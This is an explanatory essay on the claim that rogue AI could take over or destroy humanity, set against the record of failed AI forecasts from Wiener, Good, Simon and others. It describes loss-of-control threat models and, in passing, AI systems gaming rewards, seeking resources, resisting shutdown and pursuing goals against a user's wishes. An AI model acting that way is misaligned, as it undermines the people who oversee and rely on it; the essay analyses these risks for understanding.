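# Rogue AI as an existential threat and the record of failed AI predictions since the 1960s

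## The takeover claim and the objection that AI predictions fail

Since about 1960, some scientists have argued that machines more capable than people could escape human control and rule, harm or destroy humanity. They claim that if people build AI systems that far outperform them, and those systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, the systems could permanently take control of humanity's future. In some versions of this claim, people survive but are powerless, while in others everyone dies.

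Over the same decades, AI researchers repeatedly predicted dates by which machines would be as capable as people, and many of those dates passed without such machines. Critics argue that a field so often wrong about when thinking machines would arrive has not earned much trust when it predicts that those machines will destroy humanity.

### The terms

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call this "AI" in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, but acknowledge that the usage is old-fashioned and offer "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as the clearer modern term. Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Both terms describe only a machine's ability, not how it would use that ability.

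Whether an AI is rogue depends on how it behaves. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a definition from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which describes rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals counter to human interests while "evading our attempts to redirect or deactivate them". A system must meet both conditions to be rogue. A navigation program that sends drivers to the wrong town pursues the wrong goal, but it does nothing to stop a programmer from fixing it, so it is defective rather than rogue.

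An AI system can come to pursue the wrong goal by accident. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, developers give the system a numerical reward for certain results. The reward is a proxy for what they want, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the danger to optimisation rather than hatred of people. More resources and continued operation help with many tasks, so a system may come to favour them as means even if nobody set them as goals. Popular accounts often omit the paper's qualification that this does not mean every capable AI will seek power or resist intervention.

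Some experts dislike applying the word "goal" to AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, one participant attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another described a system that writes its own checklist for a job, such as moving a database to a new language, and then pursues an item on the list against its user's wishes. That participant was willing to call the item the AI's goal. This limited sense of "goal" is enough for the takeover claim, which depends on what outcome a system steers towards and whether people can stop it, not on whether it wants anything as a person does.

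Official documents usually use the term "loss of control" for what others call takeover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to shape, gives loss of control its own section under malfunctions. The section concerns scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, these may arise if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, compared existing definitions and found that some include failures already happening today, while others require that people have no clear path to regaining control. Takeover fits the strict definitions because it means a loss of control that people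 cannot reverse.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of cause and effect, and in some of the chains nobody dies. Instead, AI makes the decisions and people lose their agency and power, which the speakers count as the existential threat. A critic who shows that AI would struggle to kill everyone has therefore answered only part of the claim.

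### The objection and who holds it

The case against trusting expert predictions about AI can start with the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name. Four researchers proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College working on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Two of the four were Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Marvin Minsky, and a third had designed an early IBM computer. *AI prediction case study 1*, a web post in which Armstrong presented part of the same work, describes the proposal as careful and well organised and says nobody at the time had a better claim to be called an expert, but concludes that its predictions were very wrong.

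Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so warnings about one rely heavily on the judgement of people who know AI. These experts have a poor record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and that record would count less against them if they had been careless. Armstrong and colleagues, who are far from hostile to the idea that AI is dangerous, also find expert timelines unreliable. Catastrophe seems harder to predict than arrival, because it requires the arrival and then several further things to go wrong. According to this objection, people who failed at the easier question for decades should not get the benefit of the doubt on the harder one.

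Some people who warn of an AI catastrophe have also made failed predictions about AI. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously outdo them. Prospect recalled the remark in 2025 and described him as an imperfect forecaster. Hinton has since won a Nobel prize and now warns of human extinction.

People still make this objection. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Within days the science writer Philip Ball replied in The New World with *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Its subheading says that people who work in AI are no gurus, that "most of their predictions have been wrong", and that working in the industry makes them less reliable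 as commentators. Ball does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of bad faith, but he complains that interviewers never asked how Hubinger had arrived at a figure for the risk, which seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". He is just as scornful of the industry's optimistic forecasts, such as AI eliminating all disease in a decade or so, and he worries that talk of extinction hides fraud, deepfakes and other harms that are already here. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complained again that the public assumes the people who make the technology know best.

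The political scientist John Mueller (2026) takes a different approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, which hardly discusses AI and instead lists earlier prophecies of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. They had chemical weapons in mind, but armies almost never used them in that war. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. Alarm then shifted to Japan, China and terrorism, and according to Mueller, alarmists were left with AI as each threat subsided.

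Others have drawn up similar lists. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and cites a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, written for a graduate seminar on forecasting, compares the AI warnings with *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, which used exponential curves to predict famine and collapse. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), had earlier written that mistaken predictions "lead to fears of things that are not going to happen".

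Ball and Mueller use different reference classes, meaning the sets of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Ball compares the warnings with other predictions by people in AI, while Mueller compares them with other prophecies of doom, whoever made them. Each class has a weakness. Mueller reveals the one in his when he agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If that is how the world got through the Cold War, some of the nuclear prophecies may have failed because people took the danger seriously, and their failure would be a poor reason to dismiss the next warning. Such a list can also include predictions of wars and famines that did come, but never a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

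Recht's essay criticizes the current scenarios as "design documents, not forecasts", because companies with trillions of dollars are trying to bring them about. But this also weakens the objection, since nobody was spending trillions to make predictions of famine come true.

### Four kinds of prediction

So far "prediction" has covered several different things. Armstrong and colleagues treat any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort such statements into four types: timelines and outcomes, scenarios (if this happens, that will follow), plans (if someone does this, it will work), and a mixed class of issues and general statements about the field, which includes claims that AI is impossible. A slightly different sorting is more useful for judging the takeover debate. It merges scenarios with plans, makes impossibility claims a separate type, and adds a type that rarely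 appeared in the older literature, the probability of catastrophe by a given date.

**A timeline forecast** gives a date by which AI will reach some level of ability. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed predictions from 1958 onwards, includes one by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. He wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Timeline forecasts are the easiest kind to score, and Simon's was wrong because no such machine existed by 1985.

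**An impossibility claim** has no date. Armstrong and colleagues mention a Boeing engineer who said of a ten-person plane that nobody would ever build a bigger one. Their example from AI is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 from a theorem of Kurt Gödel. In any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence". The system cannot prove it. Lucas held that people can see it is true, so no machine can match a human mind. Armstrong and colleagues reply that this argument tacitly assumes a program running on a real computer behaves like an idealised formal system that instantly proves everything provable, when it may be more like a fallible person. They add that the claim is hard to test because it puts no limit on what a machine can actually do. When an impossibility claim does set such a limit, one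 counterexample refutes it, but waiting can never confirm it. Impossibility claims that fail underestimate machines, which is the opposite of Simon's error, so a fair record of failed AI predictions has to include both.

**A conditional claim** states what would follow if someone built a certain kind of AI, whatever the date. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an example, where "it" is superintelligence. The claim can't be tested until someone builds superintelligence, so a missed date can't refute it, but no successful prediction supports it either. Until then, readers can judge it only by the quality of the argument.

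Hubinger's post, reproduced in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), puts the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Mueller jokes that if everybody is still here in ten years, the alarmists can announce that they were 90 per cent right. He has a point, because ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against such a forecast. Suppose an alarmed forecaster puts the chance of extinction in that period at 10 per cent and a calm one puts it at 0.1 per cent. If an observer trusted the two equally at the start, ten years of survival should shift the odds to only about 53 to 47 in favour of the calm one (0.999 to 0.9). Had the alarmed forecaster said 90 per cent, the odds would be about 10 to 1. The usual remedy is to check calibration by gathering many events that a forecaster rated at 10 per cent and seeing whether about one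 in ten happened, but nobody can do that with human extinction.

### What a missed date counts against

Predicting when human-level AI will arrive means guessing the pace of research and the difficulties that nobody has met yet. Someone can be bad at this and still reason well about a conditional claim, which concerns how a certain kind of machine would behave once it existed. A reader's comment under *AI prediction case study 1* gives an example from chemistry. A person who looked at early progress in the subject and announced that chemists would soon turn any element into any other would have been badly wrong, but people could still have reasoned well about what such a power would do to the world. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, accepts that overconfident predictions are as old as the field but still thinks the danger should be taken seriously, like a future asteroid strike.

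Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually but rejects the extinction scenario. He has never seen a convincing account of how a machine with the motive and the intelligence to kill everyone would actually do it. He would therefore still disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares even if they all agreed on when superintelligence will arrive.

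Yudkowsky has made both kinds of prediction. According to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, he guessed in 2001 that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. None did, which is a good reason to discount his next date. But the miss does not refute the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because no one has yet built the superhuman AI it refers to.

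With a figure like Hubinger's, missed dates do count, though only against part of it. Catastrophe from superintelligence within ten years requires that superintelligence arrive within ten years, so the probability is a product:

P(catastrophe by the date) = P(arrival by the date) × P(catastrophe by the date, given arrival)

An estimated risk of 10 per cent could combine a 50 per cent chance that the machines arrive with a 20 per cent chance that disaster follows if they do. A reader who knows that past predictions gave dates that were too early might halve the chance of arrival, which would lower the total to 5 per cent but leave the 20 per cent unchanged. Some of that reduction would only postpone the risk, because machines that fail to arrive in this decade may arrive in the next.

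None of this fully answers the objection, because the errors may have a common cause. Forecasters who were overconfident about dates may be overconfident about everything. *AI prediction case study 1* suggests that the Dartmouth group understood ideas such as language and abstraction informally, captured a little of that understanding in a formal model, and assumed the rest would follow. Armstrong's lesson is that human concepts are a very poor guide to how hard it is to build AI. If the takeover argument relies in the same way on human concepts such as ambition or the will to survive, it may contain the same mistake that led to the missed dates, and sorting predictions into kinds will not correct it.

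## Wiener and Good, 1960 to 1970: the first arguments for loss of control

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good were among the first scientists to argue in print that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Wiener set no date for this. Good gave four dates over eleven years, and all of them were wrong, but his argument did not depend on them.

### Wiener's warning

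Wiener taught at MIT and had made his name with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from it, that humans can always interfere with a machine's operation. On the same grounds, people had dismissed the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

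Wiener's main evidence came from checkers. A simple checkers program scores each move with a formula such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x measures a feature of the resulting position, such as pieces gained or lost or how freely they can move, and each w is a weight the programmer has chosen. It plays the move with the highest score, so an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick again. A learning program also stops from time to time to examine past games. It works out which weights would have matched the won games better than the lost ones, then uses those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat the man who wrote it. The programmer had chosen the features but not the final weights, so he could not foresee how the program would play.

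Wiener argued that people might not be able to stop a machine's unforeseen strategy in time. He accepted that they could eventually understand any machine they built, but he saw no reason to expect them to understand it before it had finished its work. He compared the operators to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react, and to a patient with ataxia, who may have good muscles but falls over because his limbs send him no information about their position. An off switch is of little use if the operators do not know that they need to press it. This part of the argument requires a machine to be faster than people, but not more intelligent.

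Wiener's final argument was that a machine pursues the goal as someone has written it down, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. The machine's speed matters mainly when the two differ. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and almost drowns because it will not stop. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener also described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. The factory could bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

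In Wiener's most serious example, a government uses a learning machine to decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them. It would have to learn from a war game, with rules for winning that somebody had written. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time had better make sure beforehand that its goal is the one they really want.

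This argument is coherent, but it describes something milder than a fully rogue AI. The factory and the war machine pursue the wrong goal, and people fail to correct them, but neither machine resists correction. Wiener came closest to describing resistance in a passage on slavery. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. This is the weakest part of the paper, because Greek slaves had desires of their own, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

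### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in September 1960 in Science, which had carried Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it appears to have, he argued, are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

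Samuel's own research casts doubt on the claim that nothing new comes out of a computer. He had reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of parameters whose correct weights nobody knew. In one sense everything the program did still came from him, since he had written the learning procedure. But he could write that procedure without knowing what strategy it would produce, and Wiener's argument about loss of control requires only this kind of ignorance.

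Samuel was right that machines are not genies and do not work by magic, but Wiener had never claimed otherwise. He told stories about genies because the magic in them carries out wishes literally, and a bottle factory can follow instructions just as literally without having a will.

In his remarks on intentions, Samuel concedes more than he seems to have noticed. The factory owner did specify maximum output in advance, and that was the problem. A subsidiary intention can also be one that the programmer never thought of and would have forbidden. If the task is to make as many bottles as possible, it would help to keep the machinery running when somebody wants to shut it down. This part of the reply is also badly dated, because Samuel was thinking of programmers who write out rules. Developers train today's leading AI systems, and the training sets an enormous number of internal weights that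 nobody chooses by hand, so the developers cannot simply read off what goal they have put in.

Many scientists would choose a mechanical view of people over magic without much distress. Wiener's conclusion does not depend on that choice.

Samuel's argument about responsibility, that people choose the goal and decide what to put a machine in charge of, has held up better than the rest of his reply. He returned to it two decades later, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an older paper by Wiener. In drafts of those comments, Samuel (1981) complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also described Wiener's later writing as an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judged the fears largely unjustified.

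Two quiet decades were only weak evidence against Wiener, because his warning concerned fast learning machines in control of something vital, and such machines were hardly in use yet. Samuel's drafts also suggest that Wiener did not always exaggerate what machines could do. In 1952 Wiener had thought computers too inferior to the brain to be very dangerous, and had denied that machines would soon translate languages or do the work of file clerks without human help. Samuel noted that computers had since far exceeded those expectations, and in one draft he wrote that Wiener's obsession would probably have grown if he had foreseen this progress.

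People still cite Wiener's warnings as failed predictions. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* concludes that his prophecies did not come true, any more than Butler's had. That is fair to say of some of his economic predictions. In a newspaper article he drafted in 1949, he predicted factories with almost no employees and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". But his 1960 paper makes a conditional claim about what happens if people give a fast learning machine the wrong goal and cannot intervene, and the absence of a machine takeover so far does not disprove it.

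### Wiener in 1964

By 1964 the idea of a takeover had reached the business press. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in Fortune that October, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. U.S. News & World Report had published an interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, in February, less than a month before he died. The interviewer began by asking whether computers would someday get the upper hand.

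Wiener answered that there was definitely such a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude. He blamed it mainly on "intellectual laziness". He thought people worshipped gadgets and were tempted to hand over decisions they did not want to make themselves. If machines became smarter than people, he said, that would be "just too bad", but he called the result suicide rather than assassination. He considered talk of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to "leave it all to Tin Mike". Asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he said they could if people let them.

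Wiener repeated the warning about war games and added that nobody was an expert in atomic war because nobody had experienced one. Anyone who programmed a machine for such a war would have to invent the criterion of success. He wanted systems that would show people what might happen if they pressed the button and, above all, when not to press it.

This position is less alarming than the one Samuel had attacked, and closer to Samuel's own. On this view, people could avoid losing control by staying alert and keeping certain decisions for themselves. Wiener pointed out that people sometimes hold back from using a new weapon, but he also thought that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build computers. He did not explain how a country would keep its decisions in human hands if its rivals gave theirs to faster machines.

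Wiener was usually careful about dates. In 1960, friends told him that a computer would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a forecast because he was no chess expert. He was less cautious in the interview, where he offered a hunch that within about a decade engineers would build computer memories from substances like those in genes. They did not, but this does not affect his argument about goals.

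### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War, and had helped build and run one of the first electronic computers. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat traces Good's interest in intelligent machines partly to the artificial neural networks that researchers began testing in the late 1950s. These networks consist of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, and learn by changing the strength of their connections.

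Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the best-known version of his argument in a single paragraph. With its steps separated, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
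4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step follows fairly easily. If people designed the machine and it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. One gap is that Good compared the machine with any single person. Producing a computer takes many engineers, as well as factories and experiments, and a machine could outdo each engineer without outdoing all of them together.

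The fourth step needs more support than Good gave it. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose a machine starts with a score of 100, the first redesign adds 10 points, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, so the score never reaches 120. If each redesign instead adds at least as much as the one before, the score has no ceiling, though growth could still be slow if every redesign takes years. No definition of ultraintelligence can settle which would happen. AI now speeds up some AI research, but that alone does not show that the gains will keep compounding.

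Good considered reasons why the process might stop. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. In an earlier chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he had acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and wondered in a note whether a very large brain would become impossible to organise. He thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

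Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often leave out the proviso about docility. Without it, the fifth step sounds like a promise that machines will do all the inventing from then on. The proviso is also a problem in itself, because if people must learn from the machine how to control it, they have to trust its instructions before they know how.

Good (1959) had already written in an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that the explosion could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not suggest how. This is difficult, as Wiener's bottle factory shows, because someone must put the aim into a form that a machine can follow without disastrously misinterpreting it.

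Good's proposals for control were hopeful and brief. In 1962 he proposed a single machine under the United Nations, to prevent conflict between several machines. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit and decide to join together, which he described as a possible route to world government. He did not ask who would govern the result. In 1965 he estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much as the economist J. M. Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning its value might be negative. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

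### Good's change of mind

Good's 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good knew the risks, but at the time he expected the benefits to outweigh them.

By 1998 Good had changed his mind. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and longtime friend. In it Good explained that he had written the famous opening sentence during the Cold War and now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

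The evidence for this reversal is good but limited. Barrat quotes Good's own words, and Pendleton independently remembered that Good had changed his mind. But the statement is only a few sentences long, uses the tentative verb "suspects", and contains no new technical argument. Good was already aware of the danger, since he had mentioned extermination in 1959. He added a reason for pessimism about people, which was that rivals in a race might not take the time to make a docile machine, even if a careful builder could.

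### What Good's dates count against

Good's timeline changed much less than his view of the outcome. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected four of Good's estimates.

| Year of statement | Good's forecast | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | About 1972 to 1989 |
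| 1962 | Machines that can design better machines, and an explosion in science, in 1978 | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | By the end of 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus 10 years | 1984 to 2004 |

No ultraintelligent machine existed by the end of 2004. The midpoint of Good's 1959 range was 1979, 20 years away, and the midpoint of his 1970 range was 1994, 24 years away. In eleven years, he had moved the expected date fifteen years later.

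Good hedged his predictions. His 1959 estimate assumed that someone would build the machine within a century, which he thought likely but not certain, and "more probable than not" leaves plenty of room for error. He gave the date 1978 with the words "for what it is worth". The four misses all came from one man's view of the same problem, so they are not independent and look more like a single mistake that he corrected too slowly.

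None of the five steps in Good's argument depends on a date. The argument starts with a machine that already far surpasses people, and his dates, such as 1978, are guesses about how long it would take to build one. The failed dates therefore count against his estimate of how hard such a machine would be to build.

The 1962 chapter shows how Good came to underestimate it. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that the human form developed only in the last million or so. The main problem was therefore to build a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby should then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this Newton and ask it to design a better machine. Good's reasoning about hardware was just as optimistic. He put the cost at roughly 500 million dollars,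 give or take a factor of ten, because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches. He added that even this might be too high, since future electronic parts would work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

This was mostly an estimate of the price of the parts. In 1963 Claude Shannon wrote, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Good hoped to avoid this problem with a partly random network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network and to be highly skilled with language. Today's leading AI systems fit that description, although he also imagined tiny radio transmitters connecting the neurons. He was right about the general approach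 but wrong by decades about how long it would take.

One of Good's claims about danger has also held up poorly. In 1959 he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size for an explosion, so the transition from having no good machines to having a great many superb ones would be very short. But useful AI arrived long before any machine approached that size. Muehlhauser cites R1, a program that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, though it was nowhere near human-level AI. The transition has been much longer than Good expected, which he would have welcomed because he thought a long one would give people a chance to adapt.

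That does not show how quickly machines would improve after reaching human level. Good guessed in 1965 that once engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He had no more evidence for this than for the step from the lizard to the baby, so it deserves the same caution.

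## Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky: the failed forecasts most often quoted

All of Good's dates failed, but critics looking for a failed AI forecast usually quote Herbert Simon or Marvin Minsky. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 he predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Some of these forecasts were badly wrong, but others were more limited than people now suppose, and Minsky said that Life had made up the last one.

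### Simon's four predictions

Simon made his ten-year predictions on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, his partner in writing some of the first AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years:

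1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative descriptions of what such programs are like.

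By November 1967 none of these had clearly happened.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, almost forty years after the talk, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, noted that the official title was not at stake, but Kasparov was widely considered the best human player.

Deep Blue did not play the way Simon had expected a champion program to. He helped write two chess programs, and according to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, both imitated people's highly selective search. Simon told Creative Computing (1983) that a grandmaster "looks at only the right branches". The more powerful programs that came later made up for their lack of chess knowledge with massive computing power. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about Simon's first chess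 program and laughed at Simon's prediction, "because I knew too much about chess".

Simon thought Deep Blue had won by more than speed. In *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, Simon and Seirawan (1997) pointed out that its team had also improved its chess knowledge, and that it followed up only about four or five moves in each position. If every position offers 30 legal moves, looking twelve moves ahead (six by each player) means examining about 500 quadrillion lines of play. Following only five moves per position reduces that to about 244 million. Much of this reduction came from a mathematical shortcut called alpha-beta, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined, so Deep Blue's way of selecting moves was very different from a grandmaster's.

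Sullivan's best candidate for the theorem was a proof from 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins of Harvard had asked whether certain algebras, now known as Robbins algebras, are all Boolean, meaning that they follow the ordinary algebra of true and false. Some of the century's great mathematicians tried and failed to answer the question before reasoning software at Argonne National Laboratory proved that all Robbins algebras are Boolean. The software did not discover the theorem, because Robbins had already stated the problem, and one can argue about how important it was. AI systems have since proved results whose importance nobody disputes, so the prediction has come true, but at least 29 years late.

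Nobody can say when the music prediction came true, if it did. In 1957 the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing with what Simon believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina, a sixteenth-century composer, and "a competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. David Cope later wrote programs that recombined patterns from a composer's works to make new pieces in the same style. Sullivan, writing in 1997, left it to his readers to suggest a match for the prediction. Whether the forecast came true depends on which critics one asks and how much value counts as "considerable", so it could hardly have failed clearly either.

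The long extracts from the talk in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) omit the last six words of the psychology prediction, "about the characteristics of computer programs". Without them, Simon seems to have predicted that theories would consist of programs or qualitative statements, which would cover nearly every theory psychologists have ever proposed. The full prediction is much narrower. Sullivan found it hard to assess because psychology is so diverse, but thought computer models of the mind were certainly influential by 1997. That influence fell far short of accounting for most theories, and the deadline had passed thirty years earlier.

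Simon himself thought the predictions had done well. In a 1994 magazine interview, cited in a footnote to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), he said that all of them had come true except the one about chess, and that it was off by only a factor of four. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him in 1998 where he had published the chess forecast, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

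Simon graded his own predictions generously. The Robbins proof was still two years away when he gave the 1994 interview, so he must have counted some weaker result as his important theorem. A factor of four also sounds smaller than it is, because it turned ten years into forty. Still, he had a point about the direction of progress. Skeptics were right that ten years was too short for the chess prediction, but wrong if they thought no machine could ever do it.

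The talk also contained a much larger claim. Simon said that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This was the talk's only statement about anything like human-level AI, and he gave no date for it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's book chapter about Simon describes heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians at the time. Richard Bellman, a prominent applied mathematician, thought it irresponsible to use words like "think" about machines without carefully defining them. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, he offered would-be prophets a Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell replied in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* that Bellman apparently considered their predictions incorrect, irresponsible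 and sensationalist, and they addressed each charge in turn. Bellman was right at least about the dates, which the predictions missed.

### Why the early search programs did not scale

Simon based his forecasts on programs that already worked. One had learned to tell the letter O from A, another designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play basic chess. He warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

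The example Simon knew best was the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw to find proofs in logic. Stewart (1994), in *Omni Interview*, describes Simon telling a class in January 1956 that he had built a thinking machine. *The Logic Theorist and its children* adds that the program's creators listed it as a co-author of a short article, which the Journal of Symbolic Logic declined to publish.

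The Logic Theorist looked for a chain of steps from axioms to the theorem it had to prove. Since it could not try every chain, it relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually save work but do not guarantee an answer. According to Eric Normand's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the program compared its goal with what it had so far, then chose an operation from a small set to reduce the difference. Newell had picked up his interest in heuristics as a student from the mathematician George Polya, and according to Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, he took every class that Polya taught.

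In 1957 and 1958 the same three men wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), which applied this method to other kinds of problem. Suppose someone in Leeds wants to be in Rome. The main difference is distance, and a plane reduces distance. But planes leave from airports, so getting to the airport becomes a new, smaller goal, which the program handles in the same way. GPS was surprisingly good at some well-defined problems, and seemed to solve them much as people do.

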